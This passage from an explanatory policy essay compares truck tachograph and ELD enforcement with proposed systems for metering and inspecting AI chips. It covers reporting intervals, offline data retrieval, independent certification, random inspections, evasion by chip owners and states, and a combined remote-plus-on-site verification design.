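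A rule about chips that stop reporting also has to allow time for repairs. The US time limits, which can let a truck go 19 days without being able to send its log, would be far too long for a large site. In 19 days, 100,000 chips that each sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would perform 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, more than six times the EU threshold. Just 5,000 of those chips would take a month to reach half the threshold. The time allowed for repairs should therefore depend on how many chips have stopped reporting.

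### An interval tied to memory

European companies must download driver cards every 28 days and vehicle units every 90 days, before new entries overwrite the old ones. The European Union also requires tachographs to have enough memory for all the data they must record by law. Basing the interval on memory works for vehicles because the main danger of waiting is losing data. A late download may delay a penalty, but it does not let a driver finish something irreversible.

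Memory would hardly limit a chip's meter. Storing a 100-byte signed total every minute would take up about 53 megabytes a year. Under the rule for vehicle recorders, one download a year might be enough.

A large training run can finish much sooner than that. Suppose that a company uses 100,000 chips for a run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the former US executive order, and that each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so the run takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. If the company starts just after a download, the next ones would find the run at these stages:

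| Days since the run began | Operations so far | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 24% |
| 14 | 4.8 × 10²⁵ | 48% |
| 21 | 7.3 × 10²⁵ | 73% |
| 28 | 9.7 × 10²⁵ | 97% |

With a 28-day interval, the download would arrive about a day before the run ended. With a 90-day interval, the company could complete three such runs between downloads. Weekly downloads would give the regulator three chances to act with at least a week to spare.

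Baker and colleagues estimate that detecting violations several times faster costs roughly that many times more, so weekly checks would cost about four times as much as checks every 28 days. They also doubt that detecting a violation a few hours sooner is worth much if officials then take days to decide what to do.

A regulator could instead set the reporting interval as a number of operations. If a site had to report after every 10²⁵ operations, the site with 100,000 chips would report about every three days, and a site with 10,000 of the same chips would report about every 29 days. Both would report ten times during a run of 10²⁶ operations.

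The example uses round numbers, and a real run might be faster or slower. It supports only the conclusion that the regulator cannot set the interval based on the depth of the memory alone. The regulator must also consider how quickly someone could finish a forbidden run and how long officials need to respond.

### A route that works without a network

When a US officer has no connection, a driver can save the log to a USB stick or show it on the screen. This works because the log is in the truck and the officer is standing beside it.

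Most data centres have reliable networks, so they would need physical retrieval less often than vehicles do. But some owners deliberately disconnect their computers from outside networks, especially for military work, so inspectors would have to collect those records in person.

A memory stick would be a poor way to collect data from a site that holds a valuable AI model. Some US states won't let officers plug one into their own laptops, and a company guarding such a model has more to lose than those states do. Shavit suggests sending the chip to a neutral site instead, which is more practical because most AI chips sit in servers that staff can easily remove. The owner could take out the storage and other sensitive parts before sending it.

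### Independent approval

In the EU, laboratories test tachographs before they are sold, while the United States let ELD makers certify their own devices and then had to revoke 121 of them in one day. A mass removal can also include devices that are soon reinstated. FleetOwner's *FMCSA reinstates Forza ELD after temporary removal from approved device list* (2026) reports that one of the devices removed in November was back on the list by the 20th, eight days after the announcement.

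Independent approval depends on a tester who can understand the device and has no reason to favour its maker. The number of designs should not be a problem for chips. TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), so a testing laboratory would deal with far fewer manufacturers than FMCSA does. The paper also warns that companies' own reports cannot replace outside verification.

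Understanding the device is much harder. A modern AI chip contains tens of billions of transistors, and someone could hide a flaw among them that a laboratory would not find. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) considers the difficulty of auditing the hardware the biggest problem with trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a chip that can prove to a distant party what software they are running. Open designs would help outsiders look for flaws. Shavit notes that Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD have agreed to use a shared, published design for the component that a chip's other security checks rely on.

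As with ELDs, a tester must also make sure the approved software is still running later. A chip owner could run firmware that doesn't keep logs and install the approved version just before an inspection. Shavit proposes having the chip attest at an earlier date that it has the right firmware.

### Random checks besides targeted ones

Random stops can catch offenders whom the signal misses, but only if officers can pick any truck. To sample chips the same way, inspectors need a complete list of serial numbers to draw from. Baker and colleagues consider random inspections necessary unless the chips are tamper-proof, which nobody can yet guarantee.

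Several owners could defeat the sampling by each contributing a small share of their chips to a forbidden run, since inspectors who examined only one owner would probably miss it. Shavit proposes treating all the owners' chips as a single pool, but inspectors would then have to sample many more chips.

Chip inspectors would have one advantage over road officers. Under Shavit's scheme, the owner must submit hashes of its training records before knowing how inspectors will test those records. Inspectors could keep some tests secret, as the IAEA does, so an owner who forged the records would have to guess the tests.

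### Where the comparison breaks down

An officer can stop a truck on a public road, but AI chips sit in guarded buildings, where the owner decides when to let inspectors in unless a law or treaty requires access. The officer can also see that a truck is moving when its tachograph shows it parked. The nearest equivalent for chips is the electricity meter, but power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm.

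An owner could also build a data centre that inspectors did not know about. Baker and colleagues warn that satellite images might miss an underwater one. But the owner would probably have to hire one of the few companies with experience of such work, and its staff could report the project.

Owners can divide a training run between sites, much as a driver can invent a co-driver to split the hours. Ansari cites a calculation that someone could disguise the 5.8 × 10²³ operations used to train the language model BLOOM as 58 separate jobs of 10²² each. Developers have already trained models with up to ten billion parameters using computers on different continents, although it is unclear whether this method can scale to the largest models.

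AI chips may face far stronger adversaries than hauliers. Ansari expects companies to alter firmware or disguise their work, and well-funded criminal groups to try to extract a chip's secret keys by measuring its power use. A state could edit a chip's circuits in a laboratory, but doing this to thousands of chips would be impractical. Ansari therefore worries more about a state adding a hidden flaw during design or manufacture, which would affect every chip produced. The EU can rely on national authorities to approve tachographs because they have little reason to help hauliers cheat, but a rival state's authority may want to cheat with the chips it approves.

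Chip records are also more valuable than driving logs. A driving log intrudes on a driver's privacy, but a rival company could not build a business from it, whereas copies of a chip's memory contain parts of the AI model. Baker and colleagues would normally limit a compliance test's output to yes or no, because a few kilobytes could be enough to leak an algorithm. A chip inspector therefore could not take away a full copy of the records, as a road officer does with a driving log.

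The US court that upheld the ELD rule in 2016 relied on decades of close regulation of trucking, and chip records have no such legal history. In *Compute Monitoring*, Lu (2025) sees significant constitutional problems with chip monitoring if it requires access to users' encrypted data or forces companies to build a way to decrypt it. Reporting a signed total of operations would require neither, but inspecting the full record might.

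Late discovery may matter most, because a forbidden model still exists after its training ends, whereas a tired driver stops being a danger after a rest. By the time a government discovers the training, the model's owner may already have made copies that nobody can find. The government could still punish the owner and prepare for the model's use, but it might not be able to eliminate the model.

### Where chips are easier

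FMCSA oversees millions of drivers, and most of their employers have only a few trucks. Large AI chips are much more concentrated. If ten million of them were housed in groups of 100,000, they would fill 100 sites. The real distribution will be less even, but a regulator could still know every large site and its managers by name.

The sites also stay in one place, whereas a European inspector who needs the original record may find that the company has sold the truck abroad. A chip inspector can return to the same building, compare its electricity use over several months and leave cameras or seals there. Owners could still move individual chips between sites.

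Data centres have constant power and a fixed network, so they avoid other problems that shaped the road systems, such as long power cuts and roads without mobile coverage. A data centre can report every day, and its owner will normally notice within minutes if a server fails.

Some evidence would be cheap to keep. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing customers' requests to a large model for a month would add about 0.01 per cent to the cost of processing them. Training records are bulkier, because each saved version of a large model may take up terabytes.

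### A combined design for chips

These similarities and differences suggest combining the three methods used for vehicle recorders. Chips would send a short signal remotely, the owner would keep the full record on site, and inspectors would examine parts of it on demand.

| Part | Design for chips | Closest road practice |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Daily signed total for the site, amounts declared for each training run, number of chips reporting, meter faults | Radio warnings from a smart tachograph |
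| Full record | Each chip's signed counts, hashes of its memory and the matching training records | Vehicle unit and driver card data |
| Trigger | A run close to a legal limit, too much unexplained computation, silent chips or random selection | Warnings, risk ratings and random stops |
| Fallback | Inspectors read the counts on site or at a neutral location; a deadline that shortens as more chips go silent | USB transfer or the ELD's display |
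| Custody | Owner keeps the record; regulator keeps hashes that would expose later changes | Operator keeps signed downloads |

The regulator would look mainly for computation that the owner could not explain. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this compute accounting. The owner shows what its chips did, partly by repeating some of the work, and the regulator subtracts the verified computation from the total the chips could have performed. The 100,000 chips in the earlier example could perform about 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations in 30 days. If the owner accounted for 95 per cent, the 5.2 × 10²⁴ unexplained operations would be about half the EU threshold.

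That remainder might be harmless in one month, but it would add up. If 5 per cent stayed unexplained every month, an owner could complete a hidden run of 10²⁶ operations in about 19 months. The regulator would therefore need to keep a running total. EU officers have to delete most radio readings within three hours. A similar rule for chips would make a running total impossible, so the chip rules would have to let the regulator keep its signals for longer.

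The owner could falsify the daily total, but inspectors could compare it with the individual counts. Sending a hash of those counts with each total would commit the owner to them before the owner knew which ones inspectors would ask for. This would prevent the kind of fraud in which ELD providers rewrote stored logs, but it would not help if the meter had counted wrongly.

How long the owner should keep everything is harder to decide. Keeping it for a year would match the EU rule for hauliers, and the counts would take up little storage. Baker and colleagues suggest that owners might keep sensitive data for only a few days if nobody has found a discrepancy. That would protect customers, but inspectors could not return to the data if a suspicion arose later.

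### Objections from both sides

People who favor relying only on remote reporting could argue that inspections bring back the risks that signed reports avoid. Each visit brings an outsider close to valuable models, and inspectors can examine only a sample, while every chip can report every day. Commercial demand may also fund much of the technology. Gloria Z points out that Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use protected areas of chips to prove to customers that nobody else can read their data. A regulator could use similar proofs without sending anyone to the site.

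The evidence from ELDs weakens this argument, because a remote server could confirm that an ELD file had the right format even when the hours in it were false. A chip's signature is better protection than an ELD's check values, but it still depends on hardware that the regulator may be unable to audit and the owner can attack in private. Without inspections, nobody would discover a successful attack unless someone reported it.

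Those who prefer on-site checks alone could object that a false signal is worse than none, because it would lead inspectors to overlook the owners who were best at falsifying it. A permanent connection could also give spies a way into the data centre. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) warns that some methods of verifying what chips do could give a regulator far-reaching control over them. Inspectors can already visit a data centre, but nobody has built a secure meter.

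Random inspections limit the damage from a false signal, and a link that only carries data outwards would be harder to abuse. On-site checks alone tend to catch training runs late. Shavit's calculation is for catching a run within 30 days of its end. To catch it earlier, inspectors would have to look for smaller runs and sample chips continuously. To find runs a quarter of the size, they would have to examine about four times as many chips.

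The weight each objection deserves depends on who owns the chips. A government can search a domestic company, question its staff and take it to court, so it could rely mostly on remote reports and inspect a few chips at random. Rival states have fewer ways to check each other's hardware and would need more inspections. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers what they could do if they trusted neither remote reports nor chip inspections. As a last resort, each could switch off its AI chips and let the other's inspectors confirm that the chips had no power, but both would then lose the income from running their existing models.
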